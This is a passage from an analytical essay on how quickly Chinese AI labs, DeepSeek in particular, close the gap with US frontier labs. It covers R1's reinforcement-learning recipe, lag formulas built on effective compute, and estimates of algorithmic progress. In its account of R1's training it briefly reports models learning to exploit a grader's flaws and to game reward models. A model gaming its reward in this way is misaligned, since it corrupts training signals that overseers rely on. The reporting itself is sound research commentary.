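$r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $A_i$ measures how much better or worse that attempt did than the group. Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0 (leaving out the reward for format). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely, with limits on how far each update can move the model. If all 16 attempts fail, the model learns nothing from the question, so the method needs a base model that can already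 get some attempts right.

GRPO also uses less compute than PPO, the older standard algorithm. PPO trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an attempt will turn out. GRPO doesn't need the second model because it compares each attempt with the others in its group.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became longer, and it began to go back over its own work. In the supplement to the Nature version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek reports that reflective words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. Aschenbrenner had said models would have to learn these error-correcting habits, and R1-Zero learned them without DeepSeek writing any examples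 to teach them.

DeepSeek's method looks simple, but a lab starting from o1-preview alone would not have known which simple version to try. DeepSeek decided against using another AI model to grade the reasoning, because during long reinforcement learning the model being trained learns to exploit the grader's flaws. It also had to find workable settings, such as the clip ratio, which limits how much a single update can change the model. If the ratio is too low, many tokens stop contributing to the learning, and if it is too high, training can become unstable. OpenAI could have saved DeepSeek this kind of trial and error by publishing a paper.

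R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English, was hard to read, and did poorly outside maths, code and science. DeepSeek fixed this with a longer sequence of steps to make R1:

1. It trained the V3 base model on a few thousand of R1-Zero's solutions, which another model and human annotators had cleaned up.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. It had the resulting model generate many solutions, kept about 600,000 correct ones, added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, and trained on the whole set.
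4. It ran reinforcement learning again, now with general questions as well, and used trained reward models to score helpfulness and safety.

The order of the training steps matters. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of the field, explains that reasoning skills are fragile at first, so a lab can bring in reward models only after earlier steps have made those skills solid. DeepSeek used reward models in only the last 400 of the final 1,700 steps because it found that the model began to game them if training continued for longer. The extra steps added little to the maths score. R1 reached 79.8%, according to Nature Asia, against 77.9% for R1-Zero. Most of the extra work went into making a model that people could use for more than exam questions.

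### The compute and the clock

R1 took little compute by the standards of the leading labs. DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero trained for 198 hours on 512 H800 chips, and R1 for about 80 hours on the same chips. With another 5,000 chip-hours to produce data, the total is 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. This total excludes V3's final run, which used about 20 times as many chip-hours. It also appears to exclude DeepSeek's earlier trials on a 30-billion-parameter model. A lab that already had a model like V3 and knew the recipe could repeat the two runs in under two weeks on 512 chips.

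Four months is only a rough measure of how long it took to rediscover OpenAI's recipe. DeepSeek had a head start because it had published GRPO earlier in 2024, before o1-preview came out. But it did not release V3 until December, so it may have spent part of the four months waiting for its base model. It still released an early version of its reasoning model, R1-Lite-Preview, in November 2024, about two months after o1-preview. Alibaba's Qwen team followed about a week later with a preview of its own reasoning model, QwQ.

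DeepSeek may also have had some help from OpenAI's models. Early in 2025 the press reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on their models' outputs, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). DeepSeek told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. It acknowledges that the web pages V3 trained on contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so some knowledge may have come that way. But OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, so DeepSeek couldn't have collected it directly from the product. Copying is also a poor explanation for R1's training method, which other researchers have since built on. One of them told Scientific American that R1 may have inspired almost all of 2025's work on reinforcement learning for language models.

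Secrecy also stops protecting a leader's method once another lab rediscovers and publishes it. OpenAI never published its recipe, but after January 2025 every other follower could read DeepSeek's.

### Slower cases

Some followers' gaps took longer to close. OpenAI did not publish the design of GPT-4 or of GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024. About seven months later, in December, DeepSeek's V3 beat that first version of GPT-4o on most of DeepSeek's own tests. DeepSeek could have done this without rediscovering OpenAI's methods, and V3 used DeepSeek's own attention design. Whether it had rediscovered them would not matter much to a customer choosing between the two models.

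The slowest case so far is probably training data for work that a program cannot easily check. Kannegieter pointed out in *AI Timelines and National Security* (August 2024) that most tasks lack the clear win or loss that made AlphaGo's training possible, and he called it a matter of faith that labs would get past the data wall. DeepSeek's R1 got past part of it, but only where answers are easy to check. DeepSeek even left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct.

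Other tasks need examples and graders that people have to make, and a competitor's paper would not supply them. If Liang's forecast to his investors is right, Chinese labs will have taken up to 18 months to catch up on high-end labelling, several times as long as the work on R1 took. It has been obvious for years that such data helps, so the delay comes mostly from the time needed to make the data.

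### Small methods and unreleased models

A defender of Aschenbrenner could say that R1 was an easy test, because DeepSeek reproduced the one method everybody was talking about. A leading lab may have dozens of small improvements that no customer can see. Ten methods that each cut a run's compute by 15% would together cut it by about 80%, so a follower that matched only the headline method could still need five times the chips without knowing why.

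DeepSeek's comparison of R1 with the December 2024 version of o1, which used OpenAI's reported scores for o1, offers slight evidence that secrecy holds followers back. R1 scored slightly higher on a set of programming problems (65.9 to 63.4), lower on graduate-level science questions (71.5 to 75.7), and much lower on a test of obscure facts (30.1 to 47.0). Recalling facts depends more on pre-training than on reinforcement learning, so OpenAI may have had better pre-training methods, or it may have trained a larger model on more chips. The scores can't separate these two explanations. Followers also find small improvements of their own, so they are less far behind than the number of methods they lack suggests.

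Leaders may also hold back their best models. OpenAI must have had o1 working for some time before September 2024, so its real lead over DeepSeek was longer than four months. GPT-4 reportedly finished pre-training in 2022 and came out in March 2023. While a model stays inside the lab, competitors do not learn that its central idea works, and the graphite story fits this situation much better. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said in 2024 that the models in its labs were "not that far ahead" of the public ones. Kannegieter quoted her to argue against the idea that labs were hiding breakthroughs. OpenAI released o1-preview six weeks after his article, so the model was presumably well advanced when Murati spoke. Her remark is compatible with an unseen lead of some months, but not of several years.

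### The forecast of growing divergence

Edison (2026) graded the forecasts in Aschenbrenner's essays two years after they appeared, in a scorecard that borrows their title, *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner had predicted that open models would fade while secret methods gave America a lasting advantage. Edison marked this wrong because DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max were about three to six months behind the best closed models. The grading is not very rigorous. Edison used AI to gather the evidence and estimates that AI wrote more than 30% of the text. One commenter replied that open models were far behind and that investors clearly believed in the leaders' advantage. Edison accepted that the leaders might still have a durable advantage even though open models had not faded, and promised to reconsider the verdict if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

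*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), an essay on a personal blog, credits Aschenbrenner with predicting that knowledge would spread to China, but says he wrongly expected this to happen through theft, when DeepSeek relied on published papers and reverse engineering. That is a reasonable reading of R1, although an outsider can't rule out undiscovered theft. If it is right, tighter security at OpenAI would not have delayed R1 by much, because DeepSeek already had the algorithm and OpenAI's product showed that the approach worked.

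The evidence from late 2026 is more favourable to Aschenbrenner. The best Chinese model trailed Anthropic's by 18 points on Artificial Analysis's index in November, and Liang had reportedly put the lag at 12 to 18 months in May, though other estimates are as low as three months. Even the longest estimate only just reaches the years he forecast. The leaders also bought far more compute than the followers over the same period, which would have widened the gap even without secrets. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their methods from one another and all have plenty of chips, but none has pulled years ahead of the other two, although Aschenbrenner predicted that the American labs would diverge too.

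## Turning a compute gap and a knowledge gap into months of delay

Aschenbrenner estimated that the leaders' secrets are as useful as having 10 to 100 times the compute, and Liang estimated that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of the leaders' compute. A lab with a twentieth of the chips could be six months or two years behind, depending on how fast the leaders are improving. A short formula converts such multiples into months and gives similar answers for both estimates.

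### Effective compute and lag

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by how efficiently a lab's methods use it:

$$E = A \times C$$

$C$ is the physical compute, measured in chip-hours or arithmetic operations. $A$ is the efficiency of the lab's methods and data, compared with a fixed starting point. If a lab comes to need only a third as many chips for the same result, $A$ has tripled. Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho uses this definition in *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

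Now suppose that the frontier labs' effective compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year, and that a follower always has $D$ times less of it than they do. The follower's lag in years is the time the leaders need to grow by a factor of $D$:

$$L = \frac{\ln D}{\ln g}$$

If the leaders' effective compute grows tenfold a year, a follower with a tenth as much is where the leaders were a year ago, and a follower with a hundredth is two years behind. The logarithms ($\ln$) extend this calculation to gaps that are not powers of ten.

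The same shortage delays a follower by fewer months when the leaders grow faster, because faster-growing leaders passed the follower's present level more recently. Shortages of chips and of knowledge multiply in $D$, but the delays they cause in months add up, since $\ln(20 \times 4) = \ln 20 + \ln 4$.

### Liang's numbers

The calculation needs two growth rates. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has been growing about fivefold a year. Ho et al. estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a set level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which means methods became nearly three times as efficient each year. Multiplying the two rates gives $g = 15$.

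If DeepSeek's methods are as good as the leaders' and it has a twentieth of their compute, then $D = 20$ and the lag is $3.00 / 2.71 = 1.11$ years, or about 13 months. If the fourfold disadvantage in methods and data that Liang guessed at in 2024 still held, $D$ would be 80 and the lag about 19 months.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that methods improve about sixfold a year. This newer estimate raises $g$ to 30 and shortens the lags to about 11 months for chips alone and 15 months for chips and methods together.

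Liang reportedly told his investors that DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind. All four answers are inside that range or about a month outside it. So the lag he reported is consistent both with compute explaining everything and with DeepSeek also lacking methods worth a factor of four.

If both shortages existed, then at $g = 15$ the twentyfold shortage of compute would account for about 13 of the 19 months and the fourfold shortage of knowledge for about 6. DeepSeek would still be six months behind if it had as many chips as the leaders, and 13 months behind if it knew all their methods but had no more chips. To reach the three to six months that Zhang gives as its goal, DeepSeek would need to get within two to four times the leaders' effective compute. On the numbers above, the leaders have 20 or 80 times as much as DeepSeek, and they keep growing.

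A compute shortage alone could explain a wider range of lags, because most of DeepSeek's 20,000 chips had arrived only recently. DeepSeek presumably trained its existing models on fewer than half of them, which would make the shortage at least fortyfold and the lag at least 16 months, even with no shortage of knowledge.

### Aschenbrenner's numbers

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner thought methods improve by about half an order of magnitude a year, which he called probably about as important as the growth of compute. Together, better methods and more compute make effective compute grow about tenfold a year. On that trend, secrets worth 10 to 100 times the compute give a lead of one to two years.

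Counting methods alone gave a delay of two to four years. The difference comes from the follower's chips. A lab with as many chips as the leaders but methods that are two years old has a tenth of their effective compute. The leaders themselves had a tenth of their current effective compute a year ago, when they had about a third as many chips and their methods were about a third as efficient. So the lab is only one year behind, because its chips make up for half the age of its methods.

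With the other growth rates, his secrets account for a slightly shorter delay, about 10 to 20 months at $g = 15$ and 8 to 16 months at $g = 30$. He guesses that export controls triple Chinese labs' costs. At his own trend, that is a delay of less than six months, and the twentyfold shortage that Liang described is a delay of 16 months.

The formula cannot represent Aschenbrenner's strongest claim, that Chinese labs would stall when useful text ran out unless they had a new way for models to learn. If he were right, no number of extra chips would replace the missing method, and the lag would last until the labs found it.

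### How fast the leaders' compute is growing

The fivefold figure is the yearly growth in compute used for the largest training runs, which Epoch AI estimates at four to six times. Liang's figure of one twentieth probably refers to a lab's whole stock of chips, including those used for experiments and for serving customers. That stock may grow at a different rate from the compute used in the largest runs.

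Total spending on compute has been growing more slowly at OpenAI, but only slightly more slowly at Anthropic. In a November 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Josh You found that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. If total compute grows threefold and methods improve threefold, $g$ is only 9, and Liang's twentyfold and eightyfold gaps become delays of 16 and 24 months. But compute usually gets cheaper, so the number of operations a lab can buy probably grows faster than its spending.

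Comparing whole stocks of chips may also give the wrong $D$. By Denain and Wu's figures, MiniMax used more than twice as large a share of its research compute for final runs as OpenAI did. A follower with a twentieth of the leaders' compute that used double their share for final runs would have a tenth of their compute in those runs, and its lag would be about 10 months instead of 13. Liang's roughly tenfold gap in active parameters also implies a tenfold gap in compute, and a lag of about 10 months, if both models train on the same amount of text. If the leaders also train on ten times as much text, the compute gap is a hundredfold and the lag is 20 months.

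The leaders' compute may not keep growing this fast. Frontier training runs have been getting longer by about 1.4 times a year, and Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that they will reach about nine months around 2027, beyond which longer runs stop making economic sense. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so without them the leaders would have to add chips faster to keep the same pace. Chips may run short too. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year, and the top labs have grown faster than that by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Once that share can't rise much further, a situation discussed in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, their growth would depend more directly on how many chips the world makes.

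If the leaders' improvement slowed to 2.5 times a year and followers remained just as short of compute, the followers' lag would grow to 18 months for a twentyfold compute gap, because everyone would be improving more slowly and the same gap would take longer to make up.

### How fast methods are improving

Estimates of $A$ are much less certain than estimates of $C$ because researchers can't observe a lab's efficiency directly and have to infer it from how well models of known size perform.

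Ho and colleagues first put the scores of 179 models on 38 tests onto a single scale of capability, $S$. They then assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

$$S = k \ln C + b$$

The slope $k$ is how much capability a lab gains by adding compute, and $b$ is higher for a lab with better methods. To find $k$, the researchers used three families of Llama models. Within a family, Meta had trained models of different sizes in the same way, so differences in capability should come from compute. The average $k$ was 0.168. Among the leading models $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to stay at the same capability fell each year by a factor of

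$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The estimate depends on those few Llama models. The Llama 2 family gives a 4-fold improvement per year and the Llama 3.1 family a 20-fold improvement, and the full range is 1-fold to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues did not know why Llama 3.1 was so different. They were more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out.

Their data also allow a check that needs no estimate of compute growth. The best models' capability rose 0.55 units a year. A twentyfold shortage of compute lowers capability by $0.168 \times \ln 20$, or about 0.50 units, which the leaders gain in 11 months. An eightyfold shortage lowers it by 0.74 units, or 16 months of progress. Both delays are close to the earlier estimates, though they depend on the same uncertain slope. Progress also seems to have sped up around April 2024, and at the faster rate of 0.69 units a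 year the delays drop to 9 and 13 months.

The older threefold estimate in effect assumes that every lab's methods are equally good at any one time. Ho, who worked on the estimate, calls this clearly false in his Epoch AI essay. Parker Whitfill, another researcher on the subject, argued that the assumption could make the estimate much too high or too low, and that real progress might be up to nine times slower. The flaw matters a great deal for working out how far secrecy sets followers back, because the estimate is correct only if no lab has secrets.

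In the essay, Ho's best guess is that methods now improve about tenfold a year, including post-training, with an 80% chance that the rate is between 2 and 50 times. He says this guess might change from day to day. Amodei guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. If methods improve fourfold a year and compute grows fivefold, effective compute grows twentyfold, so a lab with a twentieth of the leaders' effective compute is a year behind.

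The table shows how the lag, in months, changes with these growth rates.

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | $g$ | Chips only ($D = 20$) | Chips and methods ($D = 80$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 3× | 7.5 | 18 | 26 |
| 3× | 3× | 9 | 16 | 24 |
| 5× | 3× | 15 | 13 | 19 |
| 5× | 6× | 30 | 11 | 15 |
| 5× | 10× | 50 | 9 | 13 |
| 5× | 50× | 250 | 7 | 10 |

The highest $g$ is more than 30 times the lowest, but the lags differ by less than a factor of three because the formula takes logarithms. So it is hard to get a lag of three months or five years from these gaps. Still, the uncertainty is too large to tell the two explanations apart. A 13-month lag could mean a shortage of chips alone if $g = 15$, or of both chips and methods if $g = 50$.

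### Catching up with results that others have reached

A follower is trying to reproduce a result that another lab has already achieved, and the compute needed to do that may fall much faster than the leaders' own efficiency rises.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls. It comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of AI. For each of a series of scores on Artificial Analysis's index, the author recorded the first model to reach it and every later model that did so with less training compute, then used a line through those models to measure how fast the required compute fell. The median fall was 16-fold per year, and an average that gives more weight to the better-supported lines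 was about 60-fold. After taking other studies into account, the author settled on about 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train, and scored higher. Alibaba's training efficiency therefore improved much faster than threefold a year.

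At these rates, a lab with a twentieth of the compute the leaders used could match their result after 13 months (at 16-fold) or 9 months (at 60-fold) without buying another chip. If its own compute also grew fivefold a year, it would need 8 or 6 months.

A commenter on the full post thought the method unreliable because the estimates for individual scores varied so much. One trend line showed the training compute needed for a given score falling twofold a year, and another showed it falling 30,000-fold. He also suspected that a few inefficient models, such as xAI's Grok 3, had set the starting points too high, making later models look like great improvements. The author removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama model and still got a median of 16-fold and an average of 44-fold, and the commenter withdrew that objection. His other doubts about the rates still apply. Labs increasingly tune their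 models to the tests, and reasoning models do more of their work when people use them, so they need less training compute for the same score. Even so, the commenter forecast that the compute needed to match a certain DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold within a year, while the author forecast 20-fold.

That DeepSeek model, V3.2-Exp, shows how wrong the lag formula can be. DeepSeek released it in September 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took about $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ arithmetic operations. Grok 4 had come out less than three months earlier, after the largest training run Epoch AI knows of, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. That is roughly 130 times as much compute, yet both models scored just over 65 on the version of the index used then. If their methods had been equally good, the formula would have put DeepSeek 22 months behind. xAI may have used its chips badly,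 and a single index may miss large differences between two models, but a follower can evidently match some of a much larger model's test scores within months.

The catch-up rates also suggest another meaning for Liang's twentieth, which in Zhang's version is the compute DeepSeek used to get comparable results. Perhaps Liang was comparing DeepSeek's compute with what the leaders had used when they first got those results. If so, the compute required fell twentyfold over DeepSeek's lag of 12 to 18 months, or by a factor of 7 to 20 a year. That is faster than most estimates for the frontier and close to the author's estimate for catch-up. The twentieth would then reflect how much better DeepSeek's methods were than the ones the leaders had started with, and would be weak evidence of how short of chips DeepSeek was.

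Part of this speed comes from distillation, which effective compute measures poorly. Ho notes that distillation can reduce the compute a lab needs to match a larger model, but does not take the lab beyond that model's level. A follower can therefore look very efficient until it reaches the frontier, then lose that advantage because it has no better model to copy.

### When chips and methods do not simply multiply

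The formula also assumes that gains multiply together and that a method helps a small lab as much as a large one. Experiments cast doubt on both assumptions.

Hans Gundlach, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and colleagues retrained small language models with various improvements from the past decade removed, and measured how much more compute each version needed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that multiplying the separate gains predicted a combined improvement of 21.7 times, but the improvements together gave only 7.9. Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han found something similar in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, for Dwarkesh Podcast, when they trained small models with combinations of model recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data alone gave the same performance with 12 times less compute,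 and better recipes alone with 3.7 times less. Multiplied together, those gains would make 44 times, but by Patel and Han's yearly figures the newest recipe with the newest data gave only about 15.

Liang's fourfold disadvantage is the product of two doublings. If the two overlap in the same way, the true factor is between two and four. The eightyfold gap then becomes a gap of 40 to 80 times, and the lag at $g = 15$ is 16 to 19 months.

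The other problem is that the value of better methods depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older network design that reads text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach an easy standard of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend, they estimated that at 2023 compute budgets the LSTM would need about 350 times as much compute as early transformers. Two changes, the switch to transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text, account for 88% of the progress they could explain between 2012 and 2023, measured in logarithms. Both help more as runs get larger, so labs with larger budgets gained more from the same published ideas. At very small scale, a decade of better methods might reduce the compute needed only about twentyfold.

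Suppose a method makes the leaders' training ten times more efficient, but only three times more efficient in runs a twentieth of the size. A follower that has a twentieth of their compute and does not know the method has 200 times less effective compute, and is about 23 months behind at $g = 15$. If it learns the method, the gap narrows to 67 times and the lag to 19 months. Treating the compute and knowledge gaps as independent factors would have predicted a fall to 13 months. The difference between 13 and 19 months comes entirely from a shortage of chips, but it would look like a knowledge gap to an outsider, because the follower would get less out of each chip than the leaders do. Part of the fourfold disadvantage that Liang described in 2024 could have had this cause, in which case access to the leaders' papers would not have removed that part.

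It isn't clear that the effect is this strong at the scale of today's runs. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters, using far less compute than the 2023 budgets they extrapolated to or the runs behind DeepSeek's models. They did not test post-training, which has supplied many of the gains since. Most of the newer refinements they did test, including changes to how a transformer tracks word order and keeps its numbers stable, seemed to help about equally at every size they tried, so a follower that learned them would get nearly their full value.

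## Why a shortage of chips also slows discovery

A follower that lacks a method can learn it from someone else or work it out alone. Working it out takes experiments, which need the same chips as training and serving models, so a shortage of chips can also leave a lab short of knowledge. Liang went furthest, blaming China's talent gap on researchers having had fewer chips to experiment with. Lin Junyang complained more narrowly that deliveries to customers used up most of Alibaba's compute. Estimates of the effect that researchers published in 2025 range from negligible to crippling.

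### What labs spend on experiments

OpenAI's 2024 spending is the best documented of any leading lab. Epoch AI started with figures from press reports, which drew on documents OpenAI had shared with investors: $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving users and $1 billion for research. OpenAI had spread the research cost over several years, so Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the figure to $2 billion. It then added research to training, for a total of $5 billion, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates the two.

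The cost of the final runs is harder to estimate. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. Multiplying the low ends gives about $130 million, and the high ends about $1.2 billion. Even the higher figure is only a quarter of the $5 billion, so final runs very probably took a minority of the money even if Epoch AI's estimate is far off. On these figures, serving users took about a quarter of all OpenAI's compute spending, a much smaller share than Lin reported at Alibaba. This slightly understates the share spent on serving OpenAI's models, because Microsoft paid separately to run them in its own products.

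Followers have much less to spend on exploration. Subtracting the final runs from the totals that Denain and Wu give leaves about $4.5 billion at OpenAI, $190 million at Z.ai and $110 million at MiniMax. OpenAI could buy about 24 times as much exploration as Z.ai and 41 times as much as MiniMax. This gap matters a great deal only if discoveries are expensive.

### What a discovery costs

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training methods used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each method, Barnett added up the arithmetic operations used in the experiments of the paper that introduced it. Where he could, he also recorded how fast the hardware was.

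The table converts some of his totals into time on 2,048 H800s, the cluster that trained V3, assuming the chips run at a quarter of their peak speed, the middle of the range that Denain and Wu use.

| Method | Year | Operations in the published experiments | Time on V3's cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | $4.0 \times 10^{19}$ | 80 seconds |
| Grouped-query attention, which saves memory | 2023 | $1.9 \times 10^{21}$ | 1 hour |
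| Chinchilla's rule for balancing model size and text | 2022 | $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 2.4 days |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ | 2.7 days |
| DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention | 2024 | $1.6 \times 10^{23}$ | 3.6 days |
| DeepSeek's multi-token prediction, which trains a model to look several tokens ahead | 2024 | $1.7 \times 10^{23}$ | 4.0 days |

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 methods researchers could still have found with limited compute. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half, as would a cap of eight H100s. He concluded that export controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of new methods in rival countries, because those countries probably have enough hardware already.

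Nine of the 36 methods needed almost no computation. Most of these do the same arithmetic faster or spread a model over many chips. They don't change the results mathematically, so a few steps of training are enough to check them. But some of these checks need a lot of chips at once. Researchers used hardware as fast as about 480 H100s to test one 2021 method for splitting up a model. A company with a few thousand chips can run that test, but a university usually can't.

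Barnett's test is whether a lab could have made a discovery at all, not how many it can make in a year. Suppose that only one idea in 20 works, and that testing each takes 3.6 days on V3's cluster. A lab with one such cluster then needs 72 days per success. A lab with 20 such clusters can make the same discovery 20 times faster, in under four days, by testing all 20 ideas at once.

The published totals also leave out failed trials, as Barnett acknowledges, and often the later work showing that a method still helps in a large model. They exclude all of post-training and whatever the closed labs have found. He calls his figures a lower bound on the compute that researchers used, but not on what they needed, since they could probably have used less. The number of operations used to develop a typical new method also grew about 2.5-fold a year, which would bring the median to about $10^{24}$ by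 2028. DeepSeek's 20,000 chips could do that many in a little over two days, so the company would still have enough compute for a single discovery.

### Gains that small experiments miss

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. His team at the University of Chicago sorted methods into compute-independent ones, which help at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help only or mainly with a lot of compute. They tested several on a model with 165 million parameters, about a tenth the size of GPT-2. Three compute-independent methods together made training about 3.5 times as efficient. From the literature, Josephson credited compute-dependent methods with gains of 10 to 50 times or more, and with perhaps 99% of all progress to date. He expects hardware controls to slow a country down by making these large gains harder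 to find and confirm.

The transformer is the most important example on his list, but it doesn't fit the argument well. Its inventors ran all their experiments on one machine with eight chips. Its advantage over LSTMs grows with scale, but it was already well ahead in the very small models that Gundlach and colleagues trained. A small lab could have discovered that the transformer worked, though it would have needed a large budget to get the full benefit.

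Chinchilla's rule supports Josephson better. Under an earlier rule, which OpenAI researchers published in 2020, labs would spend too much of their compute on bigger models and too little on more text. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later work traced the mistake partly to the small models used to derive that rule. The two rules give similar efficiency in the range the OpenAI team tested but diverge beyond it, so more experiments at the same size would have kept confirming the wrong rule. Finding Chinchilla's rule took about 2,600 times as much computation as the transformer paper. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets.

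Memory savings are also easy to miss with small models. Multi-query attention, a forerunner of grouped-query attention, appeared in 2019 and was tested mostly on small models that had memory to spare. Its value became clear only when models grew. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention also saves memory, and a lab that had trained only small models would have had less reason to look for it.

Tom Davidson, who also studies whether AI could speed up its own development, objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He added that progress had not slowed even though few labs can run tests near the size of the largest models. Josephson answered that a "small" experiment at a leading lab now means dozens or hundreds of H100s. But Chinese labs have hundreds of chips too, so his answer better explains why universities fall behind than why DeepSeek would.

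Neither study covers post-training, where the evidence is mixed. R1-Zero took about 100,000 chip-hours, less than the roughly 175,000 inferred from the table for multi-head latent attention. But a lab needs a strong base model such as V3 to do this with so little compute.

### Whether researchers can stand in for chips

A lab short of chips could hire more researchers to choose experiments more carefully and get more out of each one. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab that minimizes its costs will use $\sigma$% more compute per researcher. A value above 1 means the two replace each other easily, and a value of 0 means a lab needs them in fixed proportions.

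Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated $\sigma$ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their main equation is

$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + c$$

where $K$ is research compute, $H$ is the number of staff, $w$ is their pay, $r$ is the rental price of compute and $c$ is a constant for each company. The estimate was 2.58, which makes chips and people good substitutes.

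Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which the useful input is the number of experiments a lab can run near the size of its largest models. This adds a term for training compute to the equation, and the estimate falls to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In this version, extra researchers add nothing unless the lab also runs more experiments.

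The two versions give different results because models grew so quickly. Over the decade, the price of an arithmetic operation fell sharply relative to wages, and labs bought far more operations per researcher, which looks like substitution of compute for researchers. But experiments near the size of the largest models needed so many more operations that their price rose faster than wages. Labs paid it anyway, and compute took a growing share of their spending, as we would expect if they couldn't do without it.

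Everything depends on which version is right. In the standard formula, the research effort from compute $K$ and labour $L$, weighted equally, is

$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

If $\sigma$ is 2.58, a lab with a twentieth of a leader's research compute can match the leader's effort with 2.7 times as many researchers of the same quality. If $\sigma$ is about 0.83, a mildly pessimistic value that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses as an example, the lab needs more than 5,000 times as many. If $\sigma$ is zero, no number of researchers can make up for the missing compute.

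The data can't settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. They calculated training compute from the companies' known models. Epoch AI's breakdown suggests that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on everything else as on its final runs, so the assumed ratio could be wrong by a factor of 27. This error wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong because the assumption in effect holds the number of large experiments constant.

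The first estimate is fragile too. When they changed how they priced compute, it fell to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 that separates complements from substitutes, although they describe the results as qualitatively similar. In a later post calling for experiments, Whitfill and Anson Ho wrote that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still left the question of experimental compute to future research.

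Their second version may also be less bleak for a follower than it sounds, because it compares a lab's research compute with the size of its own largest models. A lab with a twentieth of the chips that trains models a twentieth of the size can run as many experiments near the size of its largest models as a leader can. It will learn a lot about models of that size, but have trouble finding out what changes in models 20 times larger.

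Tang Jie gave simpler evidence at the Beijing summit. When he asked Tsinghua professors a year or two earlier whether they could work on large models, they had almost no chips, while companies had ten thousand. Many universities have since acquired chips, he said in ChinaTalk's translation, and many professors have started doing this research. He expected new ideas to come from them. The professors were skilled, but they did little research on large models until they had chips, though excitement about the field would have drawn some of them in anyway.

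### Whether scarcity makes labs inventive

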